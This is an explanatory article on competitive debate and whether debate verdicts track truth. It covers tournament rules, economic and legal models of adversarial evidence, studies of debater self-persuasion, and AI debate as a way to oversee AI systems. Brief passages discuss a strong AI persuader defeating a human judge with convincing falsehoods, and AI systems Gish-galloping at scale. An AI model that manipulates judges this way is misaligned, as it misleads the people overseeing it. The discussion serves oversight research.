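# Competitive debate as a test of disputed claims and of AI answers

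## What is a competitive debate?

A competitive debate is a contest in which two sides argue opposite positions on a set question, in timed speeches, and a judge decides who argued better. Schools and universities run most of these contests, usually as tournaments. The largest is the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), which takes place in English every year around New Year. More than 320 teams entered the 2026 edition in Sofia, Bulgaria, according to the German debating site Achte Minute (*Sydney und Belgrade gewinnen WUDC 2026*, 2026). Western Law (2026), a Canadian law school whose students competed there, reported 121 institutions. The next edition starts in Ottawa on December 27, 2026.

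Some people have proposed using competitive debate as more than a sport, to test disputed claims of fact and, since 2018, to check the answers of AI systems. For those purposes, the winning side would have to be right more often than not.

### The parts of a debate

The *motion*, which Americans call the *resolution*, is the statement that one side must defend and the other must oppose. At the world championship it usually begins with "This House", a phrase taken from parliaments. The opening motion in Sofia was that Bulgaria should adopt a progressive tax system. Others concerned the record of the Saudi crown prince, the worth of personalised entertainment feeds, and whether an average person in a rich country should put long-term commitments ahead of flexibility. Only one of the nine motions in the preliminary rounds was a plain prediction, that the developing world will become more democratic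 over the next decade.

Each debater then receives an *assigned side*, a position given by lot or by rule, regardless of what the debater believes. Speeches alternate between the sides so that each can answer the other with *rebuttal*, which is any material that shows an opposing argument to be wrong, irrelevant or less important than it seemed. At the end, the *judge*, who may be one person or a panel, announces a decision and usually explains it.

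Being assigned a side can change what debaters believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, just before the speeches began and again just after they ended. Sides had been drawn at random fifteen minutes before the speeches, so any systematic difference in belief between the two sides had to come from the assignment. Debaters gave more credence to factual statements that helped their own side, and they thought that side was more likely to win in parallel debates on the same motion. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they were roughly unchanged after debaters had heard the opposing case for an hour.

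### One round, from motion to verdict

The world championship uses a format called British Parliamentary, in which four teams of two give seven-minute speeches after fifteen minutes of preparation. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) sets out the rules, which WUDC last revised for the Sofia tournament. The number and size of teams and the time limits are stable across tournaments and languages. For example, they are the same in debateUP's *Documentos importantes para tu participación* (2025), a rulebook for a Spanish-language university competition held in December 2025.

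The motion of the 2026 final was "This House Opposes the development of AI systems to optimise for human influence". A short note with the motion defined "human influence" as the ability of AI systems to sway people by mimicking human features and behaviour, for instance in bargaining or emotional engagement. Under the debateUP rules, debaters must accept such a note as true.

In British Parliamentary debating the organisers announce the motion and the draw together, and the teams then have fifteen minutes. Each pair prepares alone. The rules forbid help from coaches and research on the internet, so the debaters work from what they already know. Two teams make up the Government side, which defends the motion, and two make up the Opposition. In the final, "Government" therefore meant opposing the development of this kind of AI. The eight speeches run in a fixed order:

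| Speech | Speaker | Team in the 2026 final | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prime Minister | Sydney | Define the motion and open the case for it |
| 2 | Opposition Leader | Stanford | Rebut that case and open the case against |
| 3 | Deputy Prime Minister | Sydney | Answer Stanford and build up the case for |
| 4 | Deputy Opposition Leader | Stanford | Answer Sydney and build up the case against |
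| 5 | Government Member | Sofia | Add further arguments for, consistent with Sydney's |
| 6 | Opposition Member | Cambridge | Add further arguments against, consistent with Stanford's |
| 7 | Government Whip | Sofia | Sum up the debate for the Government |
| 8 | Opposition Whip | Cambridge | Sum up for the Opposition, with no new arguments |

New arguments are banned in the last speech because nobody could reply to them. During a speech, opponents can respond without waiting for their own turn. Between the first and sixth minutes, they may stand and offer a *point of information*, a question or comment of up to fifteen seconds. The speaker can decline any of these, but a speaker who declines them all looks afraid of the other side's case, and judges may hold that against the team.

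When the speeches end, the debaters leave and the judges confer. WUDC asks the judges to decide as an imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter", someone who follows the news closely but has no specialist knowledge and no prior view on the motion. They weigh the arguments the teams made and how well those arguments withstood rebuttal. They may not supply a missing argument or rebut a bad one that the other side left unanswered, though they can give very little weight to a wildly implausible claim.

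In the preliminary rounds, the panel ranks the four teams from first to fourth by consensus, or by vote if it can't reach consensus within about fifteen minutes. First place earns three points, second two, third one and fourth none. The Sydney pair, Jack Story and Udai Kamath, led after nine such rounds with 24 of a possible 27 points. In the final, a panel of nine judges chaired by Miloš Marjanović gave them the title.

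The nine judges decided that Sydney had argued best of the four teams. They did not rule that developers should stop building AI to influence people, and the same pair would have argued the reverse if they had been on the other side. The ranking does not have to favour one side either. A panel can place the Government teams first and fourth and the Opposition teams second and third, since the two teams on the same side also compete with each other.

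The choice of motions moves the format further from fact-finding. Schwardmann and colleagues write that the senior judges who set motions try to make them balanced, with reasonable arguments on both sides. A question with a clear and provable answer therefore makes a poor motion. With more than 320 teams, four to a room, a preliminary round has about 80 simultaneous debates on the same motion. If the Government side took first place in nearly all of them, the judges would have failed to write a balanced motion.

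### Evidence, audiences and bets

In policy debate, a long-established format in American high schools, debaters argue from documents. Two teams of two face each other, and the resolution stays the same for the whole school year. In January 2026, the national federation of state high-school associations announced the resolution for 2026–27, that the federal government should establish national health insurance (NFHS, 2026). The affirmative team proposes a specific plan that falls under the resolution, and the negative team argues that the plan would do more harm than good. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), each of the four debaters gives one eight-minute speech to build a case and one five-minute rebuttal. Each also questions an opponent for three minutes and answers questions for another three. Teams switch sides from round to round, according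 to the association's *Debate 101*, so every pair has to be ready to argue both for and against.

Debaters may prepare as much as they like in advance. In *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, a talk about four years in the activity, a former competitor recalled that the best debaters spent about ten weeks of the summer at camps, researching and practising for the coming year. They built large files of quotations from articles and books, sorted by argument, with answers to whatever they expected opponents to say. In a year when the resolution concerned engagement with China, the speaker's team defended repeal of the Wolf Amendment, which restricts American cooperation with China in space. Debaters also bring laptops into the round, and the Association permits internet use at its national tournament.

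A British Parliamentary judge who hears a statistic therefore usually has only the speaker's memory to rely on, and an opponent who doubts the figure cannot look it up. In policy debate, a statistic normally comes with a source that the other team can read and attack, although the team presenting the source chose and excerpted it in order to win.

In public debates, whether live or broadcast, the audience often decides the winner. Listeners commonly vote before and after, and the side that gained more support wins. The organisers usually invite speakers who already hold the position they defend, so sides are not assigned by lot. In a small number of debates, the parties bet money on the result. They agree on a question and judges, and the loser pays. These parties are also sincere, at least to the extent that people do not bet large sums on claims they think false. The bet also gives both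 parties a reason to prepare far more thoroughly than they could in a format with fifteen minutes of preparation.

### Training, persuading and finding out

People hold debates for three quite different purposes, and they often cite success at one as if it were success at another.

Most school and university debating is meant to train students. The New Mexico Forensics Club describes policy debate as a test of a student's research, analysis and delivery. Chris Paulson of NFHS expects the health-insurance resolution to strengthen research, advocacy and critical thinking. These benefits do not depend on whether national health insurance is a good idea or on the better side winning a given round, because a student can learn a good deal from defending a weak position and losing.

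A debate meant to persuade is judged differently, by how many listeners change their views and in which direction. By this measure, a speaker who convinces an audience of a false claim succeeds as much as one who convinces it of a true one.

Someone who uses a debate to find out what is true treats the verdict as evidence about the answer. The debate succeeds if the verdict is correct, and the quality of the speeches matters only if it helps the judge reach that verdict. Debating may well improve students' thinking, and audiences do change their votes, but neither shows whether verdicts are accurate.

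### When does a debate track the truth?

A procedure is *truth-tracking* to the extent that it favours the correct answer over the incorrect one. The test for debate is whether the correct side wins more often than it would under another procedure.

How debate compares with other methods matters as much as how often the correct side wins. In an invented example with 100 two-answer questions, tossing a coin would get about 50 right, a judge who studies the material alone gets 70, and a judge who hears a debate gets 75. Debate adds five correct answers to what the judge gets from studying alone. But if the same judge could have got 80 by consulting a panel of experts, without spending more time or money, debate was the worse choice, even though the correct side won three times out of four.

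Scoring of this kind needs *ground truth*, the correct answer that the experimenters know and use to mark the judge's decisions. Without it, researchers can count how often judges agree or ask how confident they feel, but a unanimous and confident panel can still be wrong. Most tournament motions have no ground truth. The prediction about democracy in the developing world could acquire one in the mid-2030s if somebody first chooses a measure of democracy. The motion on personal commitments never will in any simple sense, because the answer depends on what a person values.

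Debate would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows, but without a known answer, nobody can check whether a debate led to the right one. Researchers therefore test debate on questions that they can answer and the judge cannot, such as questions about a story the judge has not read. Good results on these questions may not carry over to open scientific disputes, so claiming that they do requires a separate argument.

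Measuring the effect of a debate also requires knowing the judge's *prior belief*, meaning what the judge thinks about the question before the debate starts. The debate contributes very little to a correct vote if the judge was already 90% sure of the right answer, but much more if the judge began 90% sure of the wrong one. Two experiments with the same final score can therefore differ greatly in how much the arguments achieved.

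### Two AI systems before a judge

In an AI debate, two AI systems, or two copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Debate is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. For example, a manager might have to decide whether a computer program is safe to run when it is too long for them to read in full. One system argues that the program is safe, and the other argues that it is unsafe and points to a particular line. If the dispute does come down to that line, the manager has much less to check. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which only one adviser argues to the judge and may be defending the wrong answer. By keeping the judge, the questions and the AI model the same in both, they can measure how much the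 judge gains from hearing an opponent.

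## Why might arguing both sides before a judge bring out the truth?

Debate might bring out the truth because each side wants the judge to see whatever the other would rather leave out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. Those people can hide facts, but the decision-maker can check anything they disclose. They found that if those people's interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can bring out the truth even when the decision-maker knows little about the subject and doesn't consider anyone's motives.

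### Nine inspection reports

Suppose a town council must decide whether to reopen a bridge. Of the nine engineers who inspected it, three found it sound and six found a serious fault, so a council that saw all nine reports would keep it closed. The contractor wants the bridge open, a residents' group wants it closed, and both have all the reports. Neither can alter a report, but either can withhold one.

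If the council hears only from the contractor, it sees three favourable reports, and a trusting council reopens the bridge. If the residents also speak, they produce the six unfavourable reports that the contractor held back. The council then counts six reports against three and reaches the right decision without knowing how many reports exist.

A sceptical council that knew the contractor had nine reports could decide well without hearing from the residents. It would treat each missing report as bad news, because the contractor would have shown a good one. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sceptical and well informed. Opposition is therefore most useful to a judge who doesn't know what is missing, which is roughly the position of a lay judge in a technical dispute.

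The result no longer holds if the contractor can freely forge reports. Four forgeries turn three against six into seven against six, and the bridge reopens. The argument still works if forgery is possible but costs the contractor more than it gains. If each forged report brings an expected fine of £50,000 and reopening is worth £150,000, four forgeries cost £200,000 and aren't worthwhile. Vaccari (2023), who studies two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests, notes that in many situations people can misreport without prohibitive effort or penalty. Debaters in a British Parliamentary round can do so when they quote statistics from memory.

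Unequal access to the evidence does similar damage even when both sides are honest. If the residents can afford only two of the six unfavourable reports, the council sees three favourable reports and two unfavourable ones. Courts have this problem when one party is much richer than the other. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) compares trials in which the parties investigate with trials in which the state does. In its model, the parties reach any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, which can produce large inequalities, so state control may still be the better choice.

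The judge also has to understand the evidence. If a council can confirm that a report is genuine but can't tell a dangerous crack from a cosmetic one, the contractor can show a damning report and still persuade the council that the crack is harmless.

Whether a biased judge can still reach the right answer depends on the kind of bias. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes two models. Froeb and Kobayashi gave a jury a prior leaning towards one party and found, in a numerical example, that it still estimated the truth accurately. Farmer and Pecorino instead let the bias multiply the weight of one side's evidence, and found that hearing both sides could make the bias worse. In the bridge example, a council that starts with the equivalent of two extra favourable reports still decides correctly, by six to five. A council that counts each of the contractor's reports two and a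 half times gets 7.5 against 6 and wrongly reopens the bridge. More evidence in the same proportions would make the head start matter less, but the multiplier would still produce the wrong decision.

### Who looks for the evidence?

The nine reports already existed. More often, somebody has to find the evidence, and the judge can't see how hard they looked. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two partisans may then be better than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), who extend their model in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why. Outsiders can verify a decision more easily than the evidence behind it, so the decision-maker has to link investigators' pay to decisions. That works badly for a neutral investigator, because evidence for a change and evidence against it cancel out, so the investigator earns no more for finding both than for finding nothing.

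Suppose a company might expand a factory, shrink it or leave it alone. Looking for reasons to expand takes £1,000 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, as does looking for reasons to shrink. The company acts only if it gets evidence for one side and not the other. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the company acts has a 40% chance of the bonus after one search and 48% after both, because the second search can turn up evidence that cancels the first. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £12,500 to justify the extra £1,000 of effort. On average, the company then pays £6,000 for £2,000 of work. A bonus for inaction wouldn't help, because the investigator could earn it without looking.

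Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the decision goes their way. An advocate has a 24% chance of winning if they search and no chance otherwise. A bonus of about £4,170 is enough to make each advocate search, and the average total bill falls to £2,000.

This advantage comes from how the company pays. An investigator who cares about being right, or whose employer can check the answer later, already has a reason to search both sides. Beniers and colleagues also point out that once one advocate has found good evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and may give up unless also paid for that outcome. Having the advocates search one after the other is a cheaper solution, but it takes longer.

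In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague E. Allan Lind tested how advocates search for evidence. They had law students play lawyers who could buy facts about a case and then present them. Some represented one party against an opponent, while others worked for the court. When the early facts looked bad for their client, lawyers who represented a party searched harder than those who worked for the court. They did not make the same extra effort when the early facts looked good. As a result, the evidence that reached the judge was more favourable to the weaker side than the full set of facts was.

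This supports half of the argument for advocates, since partisans with a poor case did search harder. But the extra searching can also mislead. If the contractor finds all three reports in its favour while the residents, confident of winning, stop after finding three of their six, the council sees a tie. The extra searching helps when the early evidence happens to be unrepresentative and a neutral investigator would have stopped too soon, but it makes a lopsided question look close when the early evidence is representative.

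In an earlier experiment, reported in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind led some participants to expect a particular verdict before they heard a case. The expectation influenced verdicts less when two opposed advocates presented the evidence than when one person presented all of it. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had only just created the expectation, and a view held for years may be harder to change. Thibaut and Walker became better known for finding that people consider adversary procedures fairer, which doesn't show that the procedures are more accurate.

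Theory doesn't settle which procedure is more accurate overall. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Its advantage comes from letting the arbitrator place the *burden of proof*, the rule about who loses if nobody produces convincing evidence. For example, if the contractor is far more likely than the residents to hold inspection reports, its silence should count more heavily against it than theirs does against them. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure dominates. In their model, the parties know more than a neutral investigator, but an adversarial court sees only the most favourable evidence each party can produce, while the investigator takes the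 average of a sample.

### Two arguments and no more

Real debates also have time limits. If each side could show the council only three reports, the council would see three against three, even if everyone had told the truth and both sides had full access to the reports. Good rules can bring out some of the information that the time limit would otherwise exclude.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the best debate rules in a very simple model. A question has five aspects, each of which favours one side or the other, so there are 32 possible combinations. The correct answer is the side that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects and the listener knows none. Nobody can lie, debaters can prove only points in their own favour, and there is time for two points in total. The listener sets a rule beforehand for turning what the debaters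 prove into a verdict. A listener who guessed would be wrong in 16 of the 32 combinations on average.

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker wins by proving any two points | 10 |
| One speaker proves two points, best rule | 4 |
| Both prove one point at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| One proves a point and the other replies with one, best rule | 3 |

Debate with a reply does better than a well-designed monologue, but only by one case in 32, and simultaneous debate does worse than the monologue. So adding an opponent doesn't always help when it takes time away from the first speaker.

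Under the best rule for replies, if the first speaker proves point 1, the opponent can win only by proving point 2, even though points 3, 4 and 5 carry just as much weight. An opponent who doesn't prove point 2 probably can't, so the listener learns about a second point without taking time to hear it. People seem to have some sense of this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine that an opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's television programmes. About 69% thought that Wednesday's report would make a better reply than Thursday's, although the two were equally informative. Skipping Wednesday's report could suggest that it didn't support the speaker's case.

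Few human judges could apply the full rule, which assigns a separate set of winning replies to each opening point. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule that people could put into words. In a debate about five cities, the opponent must answer a point about a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a point about any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule produces seven wrong verdicts, so a listener limited to rules that can be put into words would do better to hear a single speaker. In a different procedure, which produces no wrong verdicts, the first speaker names three aspects as favourable, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them is not. The listener then has to check only one point, which the game-theoretic argument for AI debate also relies on.

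All five points in this model are equally short and equally easy to grasp. In real debates, a false claim may take one sentence to state and a chapter to refute, and the other side can attack every step of the refutation. If a judge has a 95% chance of accepting each step of a ten-step explanation, independently of the others, the judge will accept the whole explanation only about 60% of the time. A one-line falsehood that 70% of judges find plausible would do better. Some false claims can be refuted briefly. For example, a debater who claims that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun cannot explain why Australia has summer while Europe has winter. But many true positions have no such simple counterexample to support them, and a strict time limit puts their defenders at a disadvantage however honest the judge is.

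### Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

The economic models mostly treat the judge as someone who counts evidence or updates on it, but there is also a psychological argument for debate, based on how people actually reason. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), observe that reasoning often leads people to distorted beliefs and poor decisions, which is puzzling if its purpose is to improve an individual's knowledge. They propose that the function of reasoning is to persuade others with arguments and to evaluate theirs. Both abilities would be useful because people depend on what others tell them and are vulnerable to misinformation.

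On this view, people are biased and rather lazy when they come up with arguments for their own position, but more demanding when they assess other people's arguments. Debate would then divide the work sensibly, because the debaters are biased in opposite directions and the judge does the assessing, which people do better.

Mercier and Sperber draw on experiments with the *Wason selection task*, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

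In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates, 32 working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals found the correct answer, compared with 75% of the groups. Many groups must have reached the answer by talking it through rather than by copying their best member, because if each student had a 9% chance of solving the task alone, only about 40% of groups would contain anybody who could.

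This is a large effect, but the puzzle is close to ideal for discussion. The correct argument is short, and once somebody points out that a vowel behind the 7 would disprove the rule, the others can check it in their heads. After that, no argument for the 4 will persuade them, however eloquent. In a dispute about the origin of a disease or the effects of a tax, a listener can understand both sides perfectly and still not know which is right. The groups also had no assigned sides and no judge, and their members were free to change their minds, so the experiment is better evidence for open discussion than for a contest between advocates.

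Mercier and Sperber's account of why people reason is also disputed. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but thinks it then came to support reflective thought and decisions as well. If he is right, a judge may do quite well studying the material alone, leaving less for a debate to add.

### How much pressure can a judge withstand?

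In the AI safety essay *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) used the evolutionary account as a reason for optimism about AI debate. If human reasoning developed largely to win arguments and people still manage to do science with it, then reasoning must be fairly robust to bad incentives. AI debate might therefore lead towards the truth even if its training rewards are somewhat wrong. Ngo added that preventing disasters only requires debate to be accurate enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than settling every subtle question.

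Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the evolutionary premise was obviously false. He argued that a mutation that let one person recognise a new and better kind of argument wouldn't help that person persuade anyone, because nobody else in the tribe would find such arguments convincing yet. It might even hurt, by making the person misjudge what would move an audience. The ability to recognise good arguments must therefore have been useful in some other way before it helped with persuasion. Yudkowsky also argued that if arguments served only to win people over, there would be no reason for convincing arguments to help people build a spaceship.

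Ngo answered that he had put the claim badly. He meant that speakers tried to convince and listeners tried to tell better arguments from worse ones, and he edited the essay to add Mercier and Sperber's wording. That removes most of the disagreement about evolution. The listener's role is then the part that matters for debate, because persuasion leads towards the truth only as far as listeners can resist bad arguments.

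Yudkowsky's second objection is that human judgement evolved to cope with human persuaders, so it probably withstands only about as much pressure as they could apply. A much stronger search for convincing sentences would find false ones that people believe. He compared this to early search engines that ranked pages by how often a keyword appeared, which was a decent way to find omelette recipes until spammers filled their pages with the word "omelette". Ngo agreed that a strong enough persuader would defeat a human judge. He hoped that debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably judge, and that it would fail only after it had helped researchers find a better method, but he said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified. The open question is how much more persuasion a judge can withstand when an equally strong opponent argues the other side.

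### When debaters want the truth

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which debate does not always work better when the debaters care more about the truth and less about winning. Two debaters begin with random beliefs about a few propositions, and each argument rules out some combination of beliefs. A debater whose own combination is ruled out moves to the nearest remaining one. Debaters like having true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, and a number called the *truth weight* sets how many changes of mind they will accept for one more true belief.

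When the truth weight is low, both debaters may refuse to debate, which leaves them no more accurate than chance. When it is high and the debate is fairly short, both argue boldly and do very well, because each argument refutes a debater's current position unless that position is already true. At intermediate weights, one debater often argues boldly while the other holds back and benefits from the first debater's arguments.

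When the value debaters place on the truth falls within a narrow range, caring more about it makes the pair less accurate. No fixed pair of strategies is stable in that range, so each debater has to choose randomly between strategies, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between options. If one debater starts to value true beliefs more, being helpful becomes more attractive to that debater, and the partner must be unhelpful more often to make them indifferent again. Refusing to debate also becomes more common if debaters sometimes accept faulty arguments, because an argument can then permanently rule out the truth.

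The model has no judge or assigned sides, and its problems arise because debaters are reluctant to give up their own beliefs. An advocate with an assigned side doesn't have to give up any belief during the speeches, so they can attack the other position as hard as possible without losing anything. But the judge may have to change their mind, and a judge with a firm prior belief could be just as reluctant as the debaters in the model.

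## What do the rules of competitive debate reward?

Debaters win by persuading a judge in limited time, and several persuasive habits work as well for a false case as for a true one. The philosopher Will MacAskill helped found effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2017 he called competitive debating "antithetical to the EA approach to reasoning" and proposed "anti-debating", in which participants try to reach the truth instead of defending a side. Tena Thau drew on experience of British Parliamentary tournaments to defend debating in *Debate and Effective Altruism*. The dispute resumed in 2021, when organisers held a debating championship on EA topics. Most of the criticised rules exist for a good reason, but that reason often has little to do with accuracy.

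### Defending a side you didn't choose

Tournaments assign sides so that every position has a defender who wants to win, even if nobody in the room holds it. Thau points out that people who must defend a side vigorously can find arguments they would have missed as neutrals, so judges and audiences may understand the question more fully. Dewatripont and Tirole's paid advocates had a similar advantage over a neutral investigator.

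But assigning sides also hides what informed people think. Suppose ten people have read all the reports on the council's bridge. If they could choose sides and nine chose to argue for keeping it closed, the council would learn something about what they think before anyone spoke. If five are assigned to each side by lot, the council learns nothing from who argues what, and all ten will sound equally sure.

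### What debaters come to believe

Some of that certainty is real, since debaters' beliefs shift towards the side they draw. Schwardmann and colleagues measured this shift with 4,854 surveys on 19 motions at four tournaments. The Munich and Rotterdam tournaments took place in person in 2019, and the Amsterdam and London School of Economics tournaments followed online during the pandemic.

Debaters answered questions when they arrived, again after preparing their speeches, and once more after the debate but before they knew the result. The surveys measured three things:

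- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, it helps the side that regrets free movement.
- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that the Government side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Leaving out their own debate meant that they were rating the case and not their own talent.
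- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side of the motion.

For the first two, more accurate answers gave a better chance of a cash prize. The chance was one minus the square of the error, so a debater who assigned 80% probability to a statement had a 96% chance of the prize if it was true and a 36% chance if it was false. Debaters who moved an answer away from what they believed and towards their own side could expect a lower chance of the prize.

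On arrival, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation they had moved apart:

| Measure | Gap between sides before the speeches | In standard deviations | Gap after the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | 5.9 points (6.9 online) | 0.23 | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Attitudes, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps, within chance | 0.05 | 0.20 steps |

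Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21% of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier effects may be larger because journals favour large effects and laboratory researchers pick unusually divisive topics. The effect on factual beliefs was still larger than the 4.6-point gap that politics produced among the same debaters.

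The hour of speeches did not remove the bias. Debaters were listening, since the average number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the online tournaments. The gap in factual beliefs may have narrowed a little. The experiment was large enough to detect a halving but could easily have missed a smaller change. In the online tournaments, most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

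Raising the prize from €5 to €50 didn't clearly help with factual beliefs either. The gap in confidence was about nine points with the smaller prize and five with the larger one, but that difference could have been chance. The tournament judges, who answered the same factual questions without having a side, would have won the prize about 69% of the time, compared with 65% or 66% for debaters. The judges also predicted the bias, though they overestimated its effect on factual beliefs by about a third.

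Hearing the other side did narrow political differences in factual beliefs. The gap between debaters whose politics matched the Government side and the rest fell from 4.6 points to 1.4 over the hour. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the contest did not reinforce those views, but it gave everyone a reason to keep believing in their assigned side. If that explanation is right, debate may inform listeners with no side to defend much better than it informs the debaters.

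Among debaters with more than the median number of years in the activity, the gap in factual beliefs was about four points, compared with ten for the others, but their confidence in the assigned side was just as biased. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the smaller gap may arise because people who resist the bias stay in debating longer.

The researchers also compared debaters' beliefs with the scores judges gave them. Debaters whose beliefs suited the side they drew scored slightly higher, even when the researchers used beliefs recorded before the draw. The evidence is weak, with a p-value a little under 0.10, and Schwardmann and colleagues ask for confirmation. If the link is real, judges give some credit for sincere conviction, and the random draw of sides decides which debaters argue for what they believe.

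### No points for giving ground

A debater who realises halfway through a round that the other side is right gains nothing by saying so, because conceding a decisive point loses the round and even a weak defence might save it. Debaters therefore use "even if" arguments. For example, they argue that a tax won't raise prices, and that even if it does, the government can compensate the poor. This lets a speaker give up one claim after another without admitting that any of them was wrong.

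Debaters do gain from concessions that leave their case intact. Thau describes a common strategy of agreeing with an opponent's moral aim, then showing that one's own side serves it better. This helps the judge concentrate on the policy's effects instead of on values. But debaters don't concede points their case depends on. A debater whose confidence drops from 90% to 60% after an objection still sounds 90% sure, so listeners don't learn how strong the objection is, as they would from an expert who admitted the drop.

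Other contests reward a change of mind. In an ethics bowl, which Thau compares to MacAskill's anti-debate, teams discuss a case without an assigned position, and judges give credit for "deliberative thoughtfulness". But an unpopular answer may then have no determined defender.

### When silence counts as agreement

In policy debate and the formats that grew out of it, judges generally treat a claim as granted if the other side doesn't answer it. Debaters call an unanswered argument *dropped*. British Parliamentary judges have only a little more freedom to reject a claim that went unanswered.

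The rule makes sense when there is time to answer everything, since silence then suggests, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, that the opponent had no good reply. It also forces the two sides to engage with each other and lets a judge with no expertise reach a decision. But when one side makes more claims than the other has time to answer, silence may only mean that the opponent ran out of time.

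Here is an invented round in which the wrong side wins this way. Each side has two four-minute speeches, and every point would matter equally if it were true. In the first speeches, the Affirmative makes twelve claims of twenty seconds each, nine of them false, and the Negative makes four true arguments of a minute each. Someone who knew all the facts would favour the Negative by four points to three.

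A reply takes forty seconds, because the speaker has to identify the claim, say what is wrong with it and give a reason. The Negative therefore has time for six replies in its second speech, and it uses them to refute six false claims. The other three false claims stand, as do the three true ones, so the Affirmative wins by six to four without having to answer anything, although three-quarters of its claims were false. To refute all nine false claims, the Negative would have to spend less than 27 seconds on each, or find a single reply that refuted several at once.

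Real judges weigh arguments instead of counting them. That protects the Negative if the surviving claims are trivial, but hurts it if one of them is enormous. *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay for debate coaches, describes a hypothetical round on this autumn's data-centre topic. The Affirmative asserts, without evidence, that data centres use so much water that they will cause human extinction. It also argues that extinction outweighs everything else because trillions of future people would never live. The Negative is ahead on every other point but never answers the extinction argument.

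Under a strict version of the rule, the affirmative wins, and it may win even if the judge gives the claim very little weight. A judge who accepted the arithmetic about future people but put the chance of extinction at one in a million would still count a trillion lost lives as a million. This rewards debaters for linking almost any policy to the end of the world. Thau notes that debaters make arguments about existential risk "all the time", though less often in British Parliamentary than in some other formats. He sees a benefit in their learning about the subject.

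### Speaking faster than anyone can answer

Policy debaters also make more claims by talking faster. They call very fast delivery *spreading*, a blend of "speed" and "reading". The talk *The Wild World of Policy Debate* explained that more words allow more arguments, which give a better chance of winning. It included a clip from a semifinal of the 2015 national college tournament, in which the speaker slowed down only to summarise and cite the next piece of evidence. The presenter, a former competitor, said that listeners could follow most of it with practice, and that debaters spent several minutes a day on speed drills.

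In the invented round, an Affirmative that doubled its speed could make 24 claims in its first speech. A Negative that kept its old pace could answer only six of them and would lose 18 to 4. If both teams doubled their speed, the Negative would still lose, but by less, 12 to 8. Each team therefore has a reason to speed up whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a slower round.

The best argument for spreading is that it relaxes the time limit. A judge who can follow twice as many words hears twice as much evidence, and a strict limit on evidence was one cause of the mistakes made by Glazer and Rubinstein's listener. But this works only for judges who have trained for it. A town council would take in less from a fast speech than from a slow one, and it couldn't tell a claim nobody answered from one it had failed to hear.

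How fast debaters speak depends on what judges will tolerate. Public Forum, which American organisers introduced in 2002, is meant to be easy for an ordinary listener to follow. British Parliamentary debating is also traditionally slower, but according to *Gradual Disempowerment from AI in Competitive Debating*, speaking very fast and making many arguments came into fashion there in 2021 and 2022.

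A speaker can overwhelm an opponent without talking fast by using the *Gish gallop*, which means making so many weak or false claims that nobody could refute them all in the time available. Eugenie Scott, who directed the National Center for Science Education in the United States, named the tactic in 1994 after the creationist Duane Gish, who often debated evolutionary biologists in public. It works because a claim takes twenty seconds to make and forty to answer. AI systems could use the tactic on a far larger scale because they can produce an almost unlimited number of claims.

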